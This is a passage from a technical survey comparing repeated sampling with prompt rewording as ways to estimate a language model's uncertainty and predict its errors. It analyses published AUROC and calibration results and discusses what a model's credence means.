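|---|---|---|---|
| Stable under both | 0.99 under every wording | 0.99 | 10 A |
| Stable under resampling only | 0.99 under the original and five rewordings, 0.01 under the other five | 0.99 | 5 A, 5 B |
| Stable under rewording only | 0.55 under every wording | 0.55 | 10 A |
| Unstable under both | 0.55 under the original and five rewordings, 0.45 under the other five | 0.55 | 5 A, 5 B |

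Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 under every wording. The two estimates then disagree only because resampling uses random decoding and rewording uses greedy decoding. The greedy answer is A every time, so rewording gives A a confidence of 1, while resampling gives about 0.55. Rewording would also give about 0.55 if it used one random answer per wording. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes an example where resampling makes a correct greedy answer look doubtful. ChatGPT correctly answered a question about a US senator's education at temperature 0, but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature.

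In the last row, the wordings differ only slightly, but the greedy vote for A is 0.5 instead of 1.

Rewording must have a much larger effect to change an answer that is stable under resampling than to change one that is not. Moving the probability of A from 0.99 to 0.01 takes a shift of 9.2 in log-odds, while moving it from 0.55 to 0.45 takes 0.4. If most rewordings have modest effects, the answers that change should mostly be ones that were already uncertain under the original wording.

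With few calls, chance can also move a question from one pattern to another. A model that gives an answer with a probability of 0.9 will give it in all ten of ten calls 35% of the time, so the same question can look stable on one run and unstable on the next.

### Errors that repeated sampling confirms

Zhang and colleagues designed their method for errors that a model repeats under one wording but not under others. In their main example, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo "Is 3691 a prime number?" It replied that the number was divisible by 7 and 13, and it also answered in further samples that 3691 was not prime. But the model correctly answered that 3691 was prime when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" or "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?"

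One study compared the two methods on 500 questions about prime numbers and 500 about whether a state had ever had a senator who attended a certain college. It paired each question with a wrong answer and measured how often the model's own answers contradicted it. The model's answers were either ten samples from the original wording or one answer to each of ten rewordings. The study flagged the supplied answer as wrong when the contradiction rate passed a threshold of 0.5.

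The published rates give only a minimum for how often the two procedures disagreed on the same question. If rewording flags 93.2% of the wrong answers and resampling flags 48.2%, then at least 45.0% of the wrong answers must be ones that rewording flags and resampling misses.

| Model | Questions | Flagged by resampling | Flagged by rewording | Flagged by rewording only, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
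| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Primes | 48.2% | 93.2% | 45.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Senators | 29.6% | 97.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4 | Primes | 38.3% | 91.1% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4 | Senators | 18.4% | 61.6% | 43.2% |
| PaLM 2 | Primes | 26.9% | 90.3% | 63.4% |
| PaLM 2 | Senators | 19.2% | 66.3% | 47.1% |

These disagreements are very large, but the questions were unusual. Every number in the first set was prime, and the right answer to every senator question was no. The rewordings may have pushed the model towards "prime" whatever the number was, and a test without composite numbers can't detect this. The models are also from 2023.

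More recent results suggest that rewording corrects fewer errors on ordinary questions. *Same Question, Different Answers*, from July 2026, compares the greedy answer to each original question with the majority result across its versions. GPT-4.1 missed many of the original questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the majority was correct for only 7.2% of those it missed. The figure was 13.5% on TruthfulQA and 22.4% on GSM8K, where the model made few mistakes on the original questions. Rewording also did harm on SimpleQA, where the majority was not correct for 11.3% of the questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly.

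*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient test. A confident error counts as a "semantic illusion" if any equivalent prompt or change of decoding produces the right answer, and as a "confabulation" if none does. The test used 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings for each question.

The labels mostly stayed the same when the decoding settings changed. For the Llama model, the answers were identical only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. This suggests that differences between samples often don't affect whether a rewording can correct the error.

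Even when some rewordings correct an error, the wrong answer may still get most of the votes. Among questions where at least one paraphrase got a correct answer, the median share of paraphrases that did was only 0.17 for the Gemma model and 0.13 for Llama. If the wrong answers agree with one another, both resampling and a paraphrase vote would give the error high confidence.

The two labels also depend on how many attempts the researchers make. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being right, 30 attempts produce at least one correct answer 79% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that adding prompts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The labels from about ten paraphrases already agreed well with those from all 30.

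### Unanimous errors in a small 2026 study

In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each of 99 trivia questions from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek Flash had originally made nine errors, and it repeated four of them in all three new answers. Claude Sonnet 5 had made eight and repeated two of them all three times. The repeated errors included naming the wrong boxer and giving the wrong origin for the ambulance.

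These numbers are too small to estimate a rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 79% for DeepSeek and from 3% to 65% for Claude. Three matching answers are also weak evidence that a model almost always makes the error. If a model repeated each wrong answer with probability 0.76, all three new answers would match it 44% of the time, the rate observed for DeepSeek.

The study also can't show whether these errors would persist if the trivia questions were reworded, because the researchers reworded only the request for confidence.

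### Are uncertain answers more likely to change under rewording?

The clearest evidence of agreement comes from *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, in which Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They ran each model once on the original question and calculated an entropy from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They then tested about five rewordings of each question and recorded whether any changed the answer.

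The main model was a version of Google's MedGemma 4B. At least one rewording changed its answer to 114 of 861 questions (13%) from the PadChest X-ray collection. Entropy separated the questions with changed answers from the stable ones with an AUROC of 0.823. The AUROC was 0.821 on a second set of X-rays and 0.83 with another model, LLaVA-RAD.

The researchers didn't draw repeated samples, but because the answer is a single token, the entropy reflects the probability that unlimited sampling at temperature 1 would estimate. The result therefore compares an ideal sampling measure with a simple measure of how much the answer changes when the prompt is reworded.

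Some rewordings changed the clinical question, for example from "Is X present?" to "Can you rule out X?" Removing those rewordings barely affected the AUROC, which became 0.827.

Sadanandan and Behzadan point out that some relationship is expected, because a small shift can change an answer that is close to a tie. Under the noise model from Yang and colleagues, with noise of scale 1, an answer with a probability of 0.9 has a 41% chance of changing in at least one of five rewordings. At 0.99, the chance is 5%. An AUROC below 1 could therefore result from luck in the choice of five rewordings or from some questions being more sensitive to wording than others. We can't distinguish these explanations from the AUROC alone.

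The exceptions still matter in practice. When the researchers set aside the fifth of the questions with the highest entropy, the rate of changed answers fell from 12.1% to 5.7%. But about 38% of the changed answers were among the remaining questions, so a user who relied on entropy alone would miss them.

This version of MedGemma had also been rewarded in training for consistent answers. Before that training, rewording changed its answers to 74% of the questions. The result may not hold for models without such training, or for longer answers, which a single token doesn't determine.

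Taparia and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty on trivia questions under both rewording and repeated sampling. They split the questions into low, moderate and high uncertainty on each measure, which gave nine groups. The model was wrong on 17% of questions when both measures were low and 83% when both were high. Among questions with similar uncertainty on one measure, the error rate rose with the other. Both measures could still reflect a single underlying uncertainty, because each used only five answers, and two noisy measures of the same thing predict errors better together than either does alone. The error rates also don't show how many questions were high on one measure and low on the other.

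### A misleading "IID mismatch"

*Same Question, Different Answers* reports two statistics that look like the required comparison. The first, the "mismatch rate", is the share of questions for which the result on the original wording differs from the majority result across versions. The second is the "IID mismatch". IID usually means independent and identically distributed, so a reader could take this to mean the disagreement between repeated samples from one prompt.

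It measures something else. If $P_l$ is the share of a question's versions that receive label *l*, the IID mismatch is

$$1 - \sum_l P_l^2$$

This is the chance that two randomly drawn versions of the question get different labels. The study used deterministic decoding throughout, so both statistics measure the effect of wording.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5, mismatch rate | GPT-3.5, IID mismatch | GPT-4.1, mismatch rate | GPT-4.1, IID mismatch |
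|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 21.8% | 19% | 13.9% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA | 16.5% | 16% | 9.1% | 10% |
| GSM8K | 12.7% | 16% | 3.1% | 8% |

The two figures are similar because both compare answers to different wordings. Using the IID mismatch as a baseline for random sampling would therefore wrongly suggest that rewording adds almost no variation beyond chance. The figures diverge for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K because a few wordings produce minority answers, which raise the IID mismatch without changing the majority answer.

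Both statistics also use labels rather than answers. On the two factual datasets, the labels are correct, incorrect and not attempted, so two different wrong answers count as a match. Each version gets only a greedy answer, so the study can't show whether the answers that changed were close to a tie or had a high probability under each wording.

### Other comparisons that come close

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) correlates the probabilities of answer options between original questions and paraphrases. For four older models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.12. They may be this low because the models gave each option nearly the same probability, leaving little variation to correlate, rather than because the two wordings produced very different probabilities. The average divergence between the two sets of probabilities was small, at 0.09 to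 0.14 on a scale where 0 means identical. Confident but unrelated probabilities would produce much larger values.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares sampling and rewording on 30 open-ended requests and their paraphrases, with 20 responses per prompt from each of 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to the original prompt and responses to its paraphrases. If the similarity is a cosine between vectors of length 1, and the original prompts are typical of their paraphrases, wording accounts for about (0.821 − 0.781)/(1 − 0.781), or 18%, of the total variance. These averages don't show whether the requests with the most varied responses to a single prompt were also the most sensitive to wording.

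A comparison in *Compared to What?* (2026) suggests that a model's answers vary more when a prompt is reworded than when the same prompt is sampled repeatedly. The paper tests whether targeted changes to a prompt alter a model's answers. Of 14 effects that were statistically significant when compared with repeated samples, 12 were not significant when compared with paraphrases. This may be because ordinary rewording changes the answers about as much as the targeted changes do. But the paraphrase test also used different statistics and was more demanding, and the paper doesn't separate these causes.

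Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, computed both estimates on six benchmarks for 16 models. Their main results compare how well each score predicts correct answers, which doesn't show whether the scores agree on individual questions. Two scores could have the same AUROC even if each identified a different half of a model's errors.

Data like theirs could supply the missing correlation. One design would use 40 calls per question at the same temperature, with 20 samples from the original wording and one from each of 20 rewordings. Splitting each set in half would give two versions of each estimate, which is enough to measure how reliable each estimate is and correct their correlation for unreliability. The rewordings should not include the original wording, because shared calls would make the two estimates look more alike.

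Both estimates should also measure confidence in the same answer, such as the greedy answer to the original question. Otherwise, they would appear to agree perfectly on a question where 80% of the samples gave answer A and 80% of the rewordings gave answer B.

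## Which estimate better predicts the model's mistakes?

Neither estimate is consistently better. Researchers who compared the two on the same models got conflicting results, and most of the differences were small. Repeated sampling did better on all six benchmarks in the widest comparison. In two other studies, the winner depended on the model or the dataset. (A score can predict mistakes well without measuring the model's credence, which is a separate question.)

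### Five rewordings against five samples

Taparia and colleagues compared the entropy of five greedy answers to paraphrases with the entropy of five answers sampled from the original question at temperature 0.7. These are the AUROC values for detecting wrong answers:

| Dataset | Model | Rewording | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.636 |
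| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.383 |

On trivia questions, sampling predicted Llama's mistakes slightly better, while rewording predicted Gemma's much better. Within the Gemma 3 family, sampling did better for the 1B model and rewording did better for the 12B and 27B models, but neither score improved steadily with size.

Using both uncertainty scores seems better than using either alone, even though they don't add up to a total. The failure rate was highest, at 0.83, where both scores were high.

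On the maths problems in GSM8K, neither score was useful. For Gemma, the AUROC was below 0.5, which means that wrong answers tended to look more certain than right ones. Taparia and colleagues suggest that reasoning errors are often confident. However, other researchers got good results on the same dataset. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.891 for self-consistency, and Hou and colleagues got 0.882 from the entropy of answers to the original wording.

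The calibration figures suggest a problem with the GSM8K experiment. For rewording, the ECE was about 0.92 with both models. The paper's formula compares uncertainty with the failure rate, so this would happen if nearly every answer was wrong while the five answers agreed, which is hard to believe of Gemma 3 27B on grade-school maths. It would also happen if nearly every answer was right while the five appeared to disagree, perhaps because the software counted differently written solutions with the same result as different answers.

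A third possibility is that the calculation compared uncertainty with accuracy by mistake. This would fit the TriviaQA results, where the questions with low uncertainty on both scores had a failure rate of 0.17 but an ECE of 0.635. If so, the models got nearly all the maths problems right, and the AUROC is based on only a few errors. Whichever explanation is correct, the GSM8K results are weak evidence about which estimate is better.

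The paper is also unclear about how it marks answers. The main text counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word-sequence overlap with the reference answer, is at least 0.3. The appendix instead requires the answer and the reference to imply each other. Under the ROUGE-L rule, if the reference is "David Fincher", the wrong answer "David Lynch" scores 0.5 and passes, while a 13-word sentence that correctly names Fincher can score 0.27 and fail.

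### Sixteen models on six benchmarks

Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and scored each question by the share of pairs of answers that matched. (They used similarity in meaning for open-ended answers.) They compared this score for repeated samples with the same score for answers to paraphrases, and with a measure of their own called cross-contextual consistency, or C3. The AUROC values are averages over 16 models:

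| Benchmark | Repeated sampling | Paraphrasing | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (maths word problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (short biographies) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

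Repeated sampling beat paraphrasing on every benchmark, by 0.009 to 0.034. It also had the lower ECE on all six.

The paraphrasing results need caution because some don't look like separate measurements. On SVAMP, the AUROC for paraphrasing is exactly 0.020 below the AUROC for sampling for all 16 models, and the ECE is exactly 0.015 higher. On HumanEval and SimpleQA, the gap varies between models, but for each model it is almost the same size on all four published measures. Answers to different prompts should produce more irregular differences, and the description of the method doesn't explain the pattern.

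The other three benchmarks don't show it. Repeated sampling had the higher AUROC for 14 of 16 models on one of them, the statistics questions, and for 10 of 16 on another, CommonsenseQA. This is still evidence for sampling, but it comes from a narrower set of questions.

### How cross-contextual consistency works

C3 keeps the question's wording and puts a neutral sentence before it. For example, it puts "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. GPT-4.1 writes the sentences, which must stay on topic without supporting or contradicting any answer. A filter then removes sentences that are too similar to earlier ones.

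The method collects 30 answers to the original prompt and 30 to prompts with an added sentence. If $p_a$ is the share of the first set that gives answer *a*, and $q_a$ is the share of the second, then for answers that either match or don't,

$$\text{C3} = 1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a-q_a)^2$$

apart from a small correction for the number of samples. Suppose the answers are 90% A and 10% B for the original prompt, and 70% A and 30% B with the added sentences. The two differences are 0.2 each, so C3 is 1 − 0.08/2 = 0.96. If the model always answered A before and always B afterwards, C3 would be 0.

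This formula measures whether the added sentences change the mix of answers, not whether the answers agree with each other. A model that guesses at random would therefore look highly credible, because if it splits evenly between A and B with and without the added sentences, it gets a C3 of 1, the same as a model that always answers A.

The published results are hard to reconcile with the formula. When Gemma 3 4B stated its own confidence on SimpleQA, the ECE was 0.952, so the model was presumably right on no more than about 5% of the questions. The ECE for C3 was 0.193, which puts the average C3 below 0.25. To get an average that low, the answers to the prompts with added sentences would have to agree with one another at least 93% of the time and almost never match the answers to the original prompt. But the answers to the original prompt agreed with one another at most 59% of the time. (This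 assumes that both scores match answers by the same rule.)

Wu and colleagues also tested a simpler version, which takes one answer from each set and calculates how often the two match. It gives 0.5 to the model that splits evenly, so it does measure agreement. On SimpleQA, it had an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.823 for C3 and 0.792 for repeated sampling. C3 worked nearly as well with random text from the web in place of GPT-4.1's sentences, with an AUROC of 0.801.

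Added sentences may be safer than paraphrases because they leave the question unchanged. On the statistics questions, the added sentences did not systematically raise or lower accuracy across 26 models. However, C3 uses 60 answers per question, twice as many as the sampling score, so part of its advantage could come from the extra answers.

### SPUQ and its later results

An earlier method, *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), combined rewording with a change of temperature. When asked whether Jay-Z would reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar, GPT-3 wrongly answered "No" with a probability of 92%. It answered "Yes" to two of four paraphrases and "No" to the other two, each with a probability of at least 83%. Repeated sampling of the original question would give a confidence of about 92% in the wrong answer, compared with 50% from the paraphrases.

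SPUQ scores the original answer $y_0$ by its similarity *s* to the answers $y_i$ from the changed prompts $x_i$:

$$c = \frac{\sum_i s(y_0,y_i)\, s(x_0,x_i)}{\sum_i s(x_0,x_i)}$$

The weights $s(x_0,x_i)$ give less influence to prompts that differ a lot from the original prompt $x_0$, so a bad paraphrase distorts the estimate less.

On four question-answering datasets and five models from OpenAI and Google, SPUQ reduced ECE by about 50% on average compared with existing methods. When Gao and colleagues tested its components separately, raising the temperature above the original 0.7 lowered ECE, but choosing temperatures at random did not help. Paraphrasing had the lowest ECE in more than half of the tests, ahead of changes to punctuation or spacing and changes to the system message, which tells the model what role to play. Adding prompts beyond about five brought little further benefit.

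The overall gain can't be credited to rewording alone, because SPUQ could also change the temperature. Gao and colleagues chose SPUQ's settings by comparing their ECE on 30 questions, and repeated this five times. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, they chose a higher temperature all five times and paraphrasing four times. With the temperature raised by 1.3, paraphrasing had an ECE of 0.102 and punctuation changes had an ECE of 0.103. Paraphrasing with a smaller temperature increase had the lowest ECE, 0.082.

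A lower ECE doesn't guarantee a better ranking. SPUQ's confidence had the highest correlation with accuracy in most cases, which suggests that the ranking also improved, but Gao and colleagues did not report AUROC.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, June 2026) tested methods that need only a model's text output. It used four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, and 500 questions from each dataset. SPUQ used one answer to the original question and one to each of four rewordings, all sampled at the same high temperature. The methods without rewording used five answers to the original question, sampled at temperature 1.

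The closest comparison is with semantic embedding uncertainty, which also measures the similarity of answers by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. SelfCheckGPT instead measures how far the samples contradict the answer, and semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning. Averaging the published AUROC values over the four models gives:

| Method | Prompts | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Average |
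|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUQ | reworded | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | unchanged | 0.766 | 0.773 | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| SelfCheckGPT | unchanged | 0.782 | 0.803 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Semantic entropy | unchanged | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

SPUQ predicted mistakes better than semantic embedding uncertainty for all four models on TriviaQA and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. It did worse for all four on CoQA, whose questions belong to a conversation about a passage. The agreement among the models on each dataset is better evidence than any single comparison, because a single AUROC value can be imprecise. For example, GPT-5-mini got only about 58 of its 500 trivia questions wrong, so the standard error of one of its AUROC values is nearly 0.04.

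The rule for comparing answers mattered about as much as the choice between rewording and resampling. SelfCheckGPT and semantic embedding uncertainty both leave the question's wording unchanged, yet SelfCheckGPT scored 0.018 higher on average. Wang and Zhang call SPUQ, which rewords the question, competitive but not leading. Inverse-Entropy, which also rewords the question, averaged 0.756.

Adding the model's stated confidence helped more than switching between the two estimates. The best method in the evaluation, SteerConf, had an average AUROC of 0.826. It asks the model for an answer and a confidence under several instructions, some of which push for more caution. It then combines the average confidence with the consistency of the responses. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly found that two samples scored by both agreement and stated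 confidence beat many more samples scored by either measure alone.

### Why do the results conflict?

The three main comparisons differ in several ways at once:

| | Taparia and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Wang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to rewordings | greedy | random, temperature 1 | random, high temperature |
| Repeated samples | 5 at temperature 0.7 | 30 at temperature 1 | 5 at temperature 1 |
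| Rule for a correct answer | word overlap or implication | at least half of the sampled answers are right | GPT-5.1 compares the answer with the reference |
| Higher AUROC | depends on the model | repeated sampling | depends on the dataset and method |

The models' age can't fully explain why the results differ. For Gemma 3 27B, rewording worked better in the TriviaQA test by Taparia and colleagues, but repeated sampling worked better on all six benchmarks used by Wu and colleagues. For GPT-5-mini, a newer model, SPUQ worked better than semantic embedding uncertainty on two datasets and worse on a third. Post-training may matter more than age, since the fixed-budget gain that Cox and colleagues found was large for a chat model and almost zero for its base version.

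**Changes in accuracy.** In Yang and colleagues' experiments, rewording raised AUROC but also created new mistakes, which may have been easy to detect. Wang and Zhang avoided this problem by giving every method in the table above the same answers to score. The model had produced these answers from the original question at a low temperature. SPUQ still did better than semantic embedding uncertainty on two datasets, so rewording can help detect mistakes the model makes under the original wording.

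**Number of calls and temperature.** A few samples at a low temperature often agree completely, which makes many questions impossible to rank. Suppose a model gives each of its right answers a probability of 0.99 and each of its wrong answers 0.9, with one alternative in each case. The AUROC of the vote share then depends heavily on the settings:

| Samples from the original wording | AUROC |
|---|---|
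| 5 at temperature 0.7 | 0.59 |
| 5 at temperature 1 | 0.68 |
| 30 at temperature 1 | 0.95 |

This could explain much of the poor result for sampling with Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. *The Alignment Paradox* reports a similar case. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, while the entropy of the model's final token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.686 and 0.732, respectively. These probabilities can be computed without rewording the prompt, so the original prompt contained useful information that the samples missed.

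Rewording can make up for some of this loss because it adds variation, much as a higher temperature does. Its advantage should then shrink as the number of samples grows. The results fit this explanation. Rewording predicted mistakes better with five calls in some tests and with six or twelve in those of Cox and colleagues, but worse in the study with 30. The studies also differ in other ways, so these results don't prove the explanation.

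**Greedy or random answers.** The better choice depends on what distinguishes the model's wrong answers from its right ones. Suppose every right answer has a probability of 0.9 under all wordings. In one model, wrong answers have a probability of 0.9 under the original and three-quarters of the rewordings, but 0.1 under the rest. In another, wrong answers have a probability of 0.6 under every wording. With five calls at temperature 1, or five greedy answers, the AUROC values are:

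| Wrong answers | Repeated sampling | One greedy answer per rewording | One random answer per rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change with the wording | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Are less probable under every wording | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Greedy answers to rewordings detect only the first kind of mistake, and repeated sampling detects only the second. Random answers to rewordings detect both, but they are less sensitive to the first kind than greedy answers are. Either method could therefore predict better, depending on which mistakes the model makes. Rewording can predict mistakes better even without greedy decoding, as SPUQ did with random answers in the evaluation by Wang and Zhang.

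**Paraphrase quality.** Wu and colleagues attribute the weak results for paraphrasing partly to changes in meaning, but they don't compare good paraphrases with bad ones. SPUQ's poor results on CoQA may have a similar cause, since questions that refer back to a conversation could be harder to reword without changing their meaning. Wang and Zhang instead suggest that long conversations add uncertainty that most methods fail to capture. Testing these explanations would require comparing several sets of paraphrases of the same questions, with everything else unchanged.

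Wu and colleagues' rule for scoring correctness probably favours repeated sampling. They mark the model correct on a question if at least half of its sampled answers are right. If 40% of the answers are right and two wrong answers get 30% each, the most common answer is right but the model is marked wrong, so low agreement appears to have predicted a mistake. If correctness is judged from samples of the original prompt, a score based on that prompt also has an advantage over one based on paraphrases.

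The advantage would be larger if the same 30 samples supplied both the label and the score, which is unclear from the description. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.5 and the wrong answers are all different. If 18 of the 30 samples happen to be right, the model is marked correct on the question and 35% of pairs of samples agree. If only 12 are right, it is marked wrong and 15% agree. Chance variation in the samples would therefore move the label and the score in the same direction, which would not happen with a score based on answers to paraphrases.

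The evidence rules out model age and lost accuracy as complete explanations, but it can't separate the effects of the number of calls, the temperature and the scoring rule. Wu and colleagues could test the effect of the number of calls with their existing data by recalculating both scores from five answers per question. To separate rewording from temperature, researchers would also need to sample the original question at a higher temperature and score the same fixed set of answers.

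## Which variation is the model's uncertainty and which is measurement noise?

Comparing AUROC values can't answer this question, because a model can be confident and wrong. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in each of 100 answers, and 70 of them are right. An estimate that returned 0.95 every time would match the model's credence exactly, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Another estimate might return 0.9 for the right answers and 0.4 for the wrong ones, perhaps because rewording the prompt changes the wrong answers more often. Its AUROC would be 1, so it would be better for catching mistakes, but it would be far from the model's credence in every wrong answer.

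Monte Carlo error is noise on any view, and more samples shrink it towards zero, but they don't remove the spread of the distribution itself. If an answer has a probability of 0.7, about 3,000 of 10,000 samples will still give a different one. Similarly, adding wordings doesn't bring the probabilities under individual wordings closer together. There are four main positions on what these two spreads mean.

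### The distribution at temperature 1 as the model's credence

On one view, an answer's sampling probability at temperature 1 is evidence of the model's credence, and differences between wordings are noise. The claim about wording is easier to defend, because credences attach to propositions and paraphrases express the same proposition. Defending the claim about sampling requires explaining why a degree of belief would show up as a frequency.

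Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* proposes that the brain contains a model of the world that can generate possible situations, and that a person's credence in an event is roughly the share of those situations in which it happens. For example, someone who hears that a room contains a sink might imagine various rooms, and their credence that it also contains a stove would be the share of imagined rooms that have a stove. If language models worked like this, counting repeated answers would be a natural way to measure their credence.

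Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define credence for language models directly. They take the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all replies that assent, such as "yes", "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more". They do the same for replies that dissent. If the totals are as(*p*) and ds(*p*), the model's credence in *p* is

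$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

One can estimate this number by asking the yes-or-no question many times at temperature 1, discarding the replies that are neither yes nor no, and counting the yeses and noes that remain.

Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it. To see why, suppose a model replies to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 10%, "No" 15%, "Probably" 15% and something irrelevant 10%.

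| Definition of credence | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Probability of any reply that assents | 0.60 |
| Assent as a share of assent and dissent | 0.80 |

The last definition ignores "Probably", although that reply also expresses an attitude to the claim. If the model said "Probably" 90% of the time, "Yes" 8% and "No" 2%, the result would still be 0.80, but it would rest on a tenth of the replies. Hofweber and colleagues have a fair reason to exclude hedges. They want to check whether a model's hedges match its credence, and they couldn't do that if the hedges helped to define it.

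Both papers also raise deeper doubts. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean literal mental states that, together with desires, help to cause behaviour, as they do in people. The evidence for such states is thin. Small networks trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true do better than chance, but this could also happen if the model had desires whose strength was correlated with the truth. A model could also represent a statement as true without representing any degree of confidence in it.

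Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, and a false internal representation can work well for that. They conclude that models with only pretraining generally have no beliefs, but that training for truthful answers could give them some. They concede that such training may reward what human raters think is true instead of what is true. Their definition also covers only "revealed belief", so it would fail for a model that lies.

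In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, vote shares matched accuracy more reliably in base models, yet according to Hofweber and colleagues, base models generally have no beliefs. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a token probability of 0.7 is an estimate of how often that token comes next, and that a false statement can be a very plausible continuation. Icard's account doesn't connect these frequencies to credence, because it takes the brain's samples to be possible situations, whereas a language model's samples are texts. A model could write varied texts about something its internal states represent as settled.

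To treat wording as noise, we also need some idea of what the measurement would be without it. Kim and Kang scored the same answers after different prompts. After the bare question, the average score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. After a prompt that asked for a guess and a probability, it was above accuracy in all 20. The models looked underconfident with the first prompt and overconfident with the second, and we can't work out which prompt to trust from the principle that credences attach to propositions.

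### Changes between wordings as a sign of ignorance

Others instead attribute the variation among repeated answers to the decoder, and treat a change of answer when the prompt is reworded as a sign that the model doesn't know.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) discusses models that grade other models' answers and calls the variation between repeated runs "a property of the sampler". In a pilot test on 20 answers, the judge gave the same scores on both runs. A reliability coefficient based on those runs would be a perfect 1.000, as it would for a terrible judge that repeated all its mistakes.

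Rewording the grading instruction can reveal variation even when a judge never varies under a fixed prompt. Zhu simulated such a judge grading 210 answers under three wordings. Over 200 simulations, the estimated between-wording variance averaged 0.177, close to the true value of 0.175, and the reliability coefficient averaged 0.865. But the variance estimates from individual simulations were very imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.183, larger than the variance itself. Zhu did not measure the effect of wording on a real judge.

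The simulation shows that rewording can detect differences that resampling misses, but not that those differences come from the model's ignorance. Cox and colleagues come closer to making that connection by arguing that a well-calibrated model should produce similar distributions for different paraphrases, so that paraphrasing accounts for only a small part of its total uncertainty. That seems reasonable, and it implies that a large effect of wording suggests poor calibration.

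A model can be uncertain even when rewording the prompt has little effect on its answers. If it is asked whether a fair coin will land heads, it should be as uncertain as possible and give a probability of 0.5 under every wording. The variance between wordings would then be zero, and all of the model's uncertainty would be in the distribution of answers to each wording, which this view attributes to the decoder.

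I think we should distinguish the random draw from the probabilities behind it. The network computes the logits that determine the probabilities, and the decoder then draws an answer. Changing the random seed can change the answer without changing the probabilities. If Zhu's pilot used temperature 1, as the main study did, then the identical scores suggest that most of the judge's verdicts had probabilities near 0 or 1. That would be a fact about the model, but it wouldn't show whether the verdicts were right.

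The user chooses the sampling temperature, which makes it harder to tell whether the spread in a model's answers is the model's uncertainty or measurement noise. Herbold and Lemmerich say that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model. On that view, the spread at temperature 1 belongs to the model at temperature 1 and not to a separate decoder. But the same weights would then have a different credence at every temperature, which is hard to accept if a credence is something the model learned.

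### One credence behind several noisy measurements

A model might instead have a single hidden credence, with wording and sampling both adding noise to measurements of it. The logit-margin model used by Yang and colleagues has this form if one treats the average margin as the credence. Each wording shifts the margin, and the sampler then adds more noise.

Even if this is right, we still have to decide how to combine the measurements. In the constructed example with four wordings, the probabilities of A are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.70. But if wording adds noise to the log-odds, it makes more sense to average those. They are 2.2 for three wordings and −2.2 for the fourth, and their average of 1.1 corresponds to a probability of 0.75. To choose between 0.70 and 0.75, we would have to know how wording adds noise.

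Taparia and colleagues also separate the model's lack of knowledge from the uncertainty due to paraphrasing and decoding. They estimate it by how much the models in an ensemble disagree. However, disagreement within a group is an imperfect guide to what one model believes. If all the models learned the same misconception, they would agree. If one knows the answer and another doesn't, they may disagree, but the disagreement doesn't show which one lacks the knowledge.

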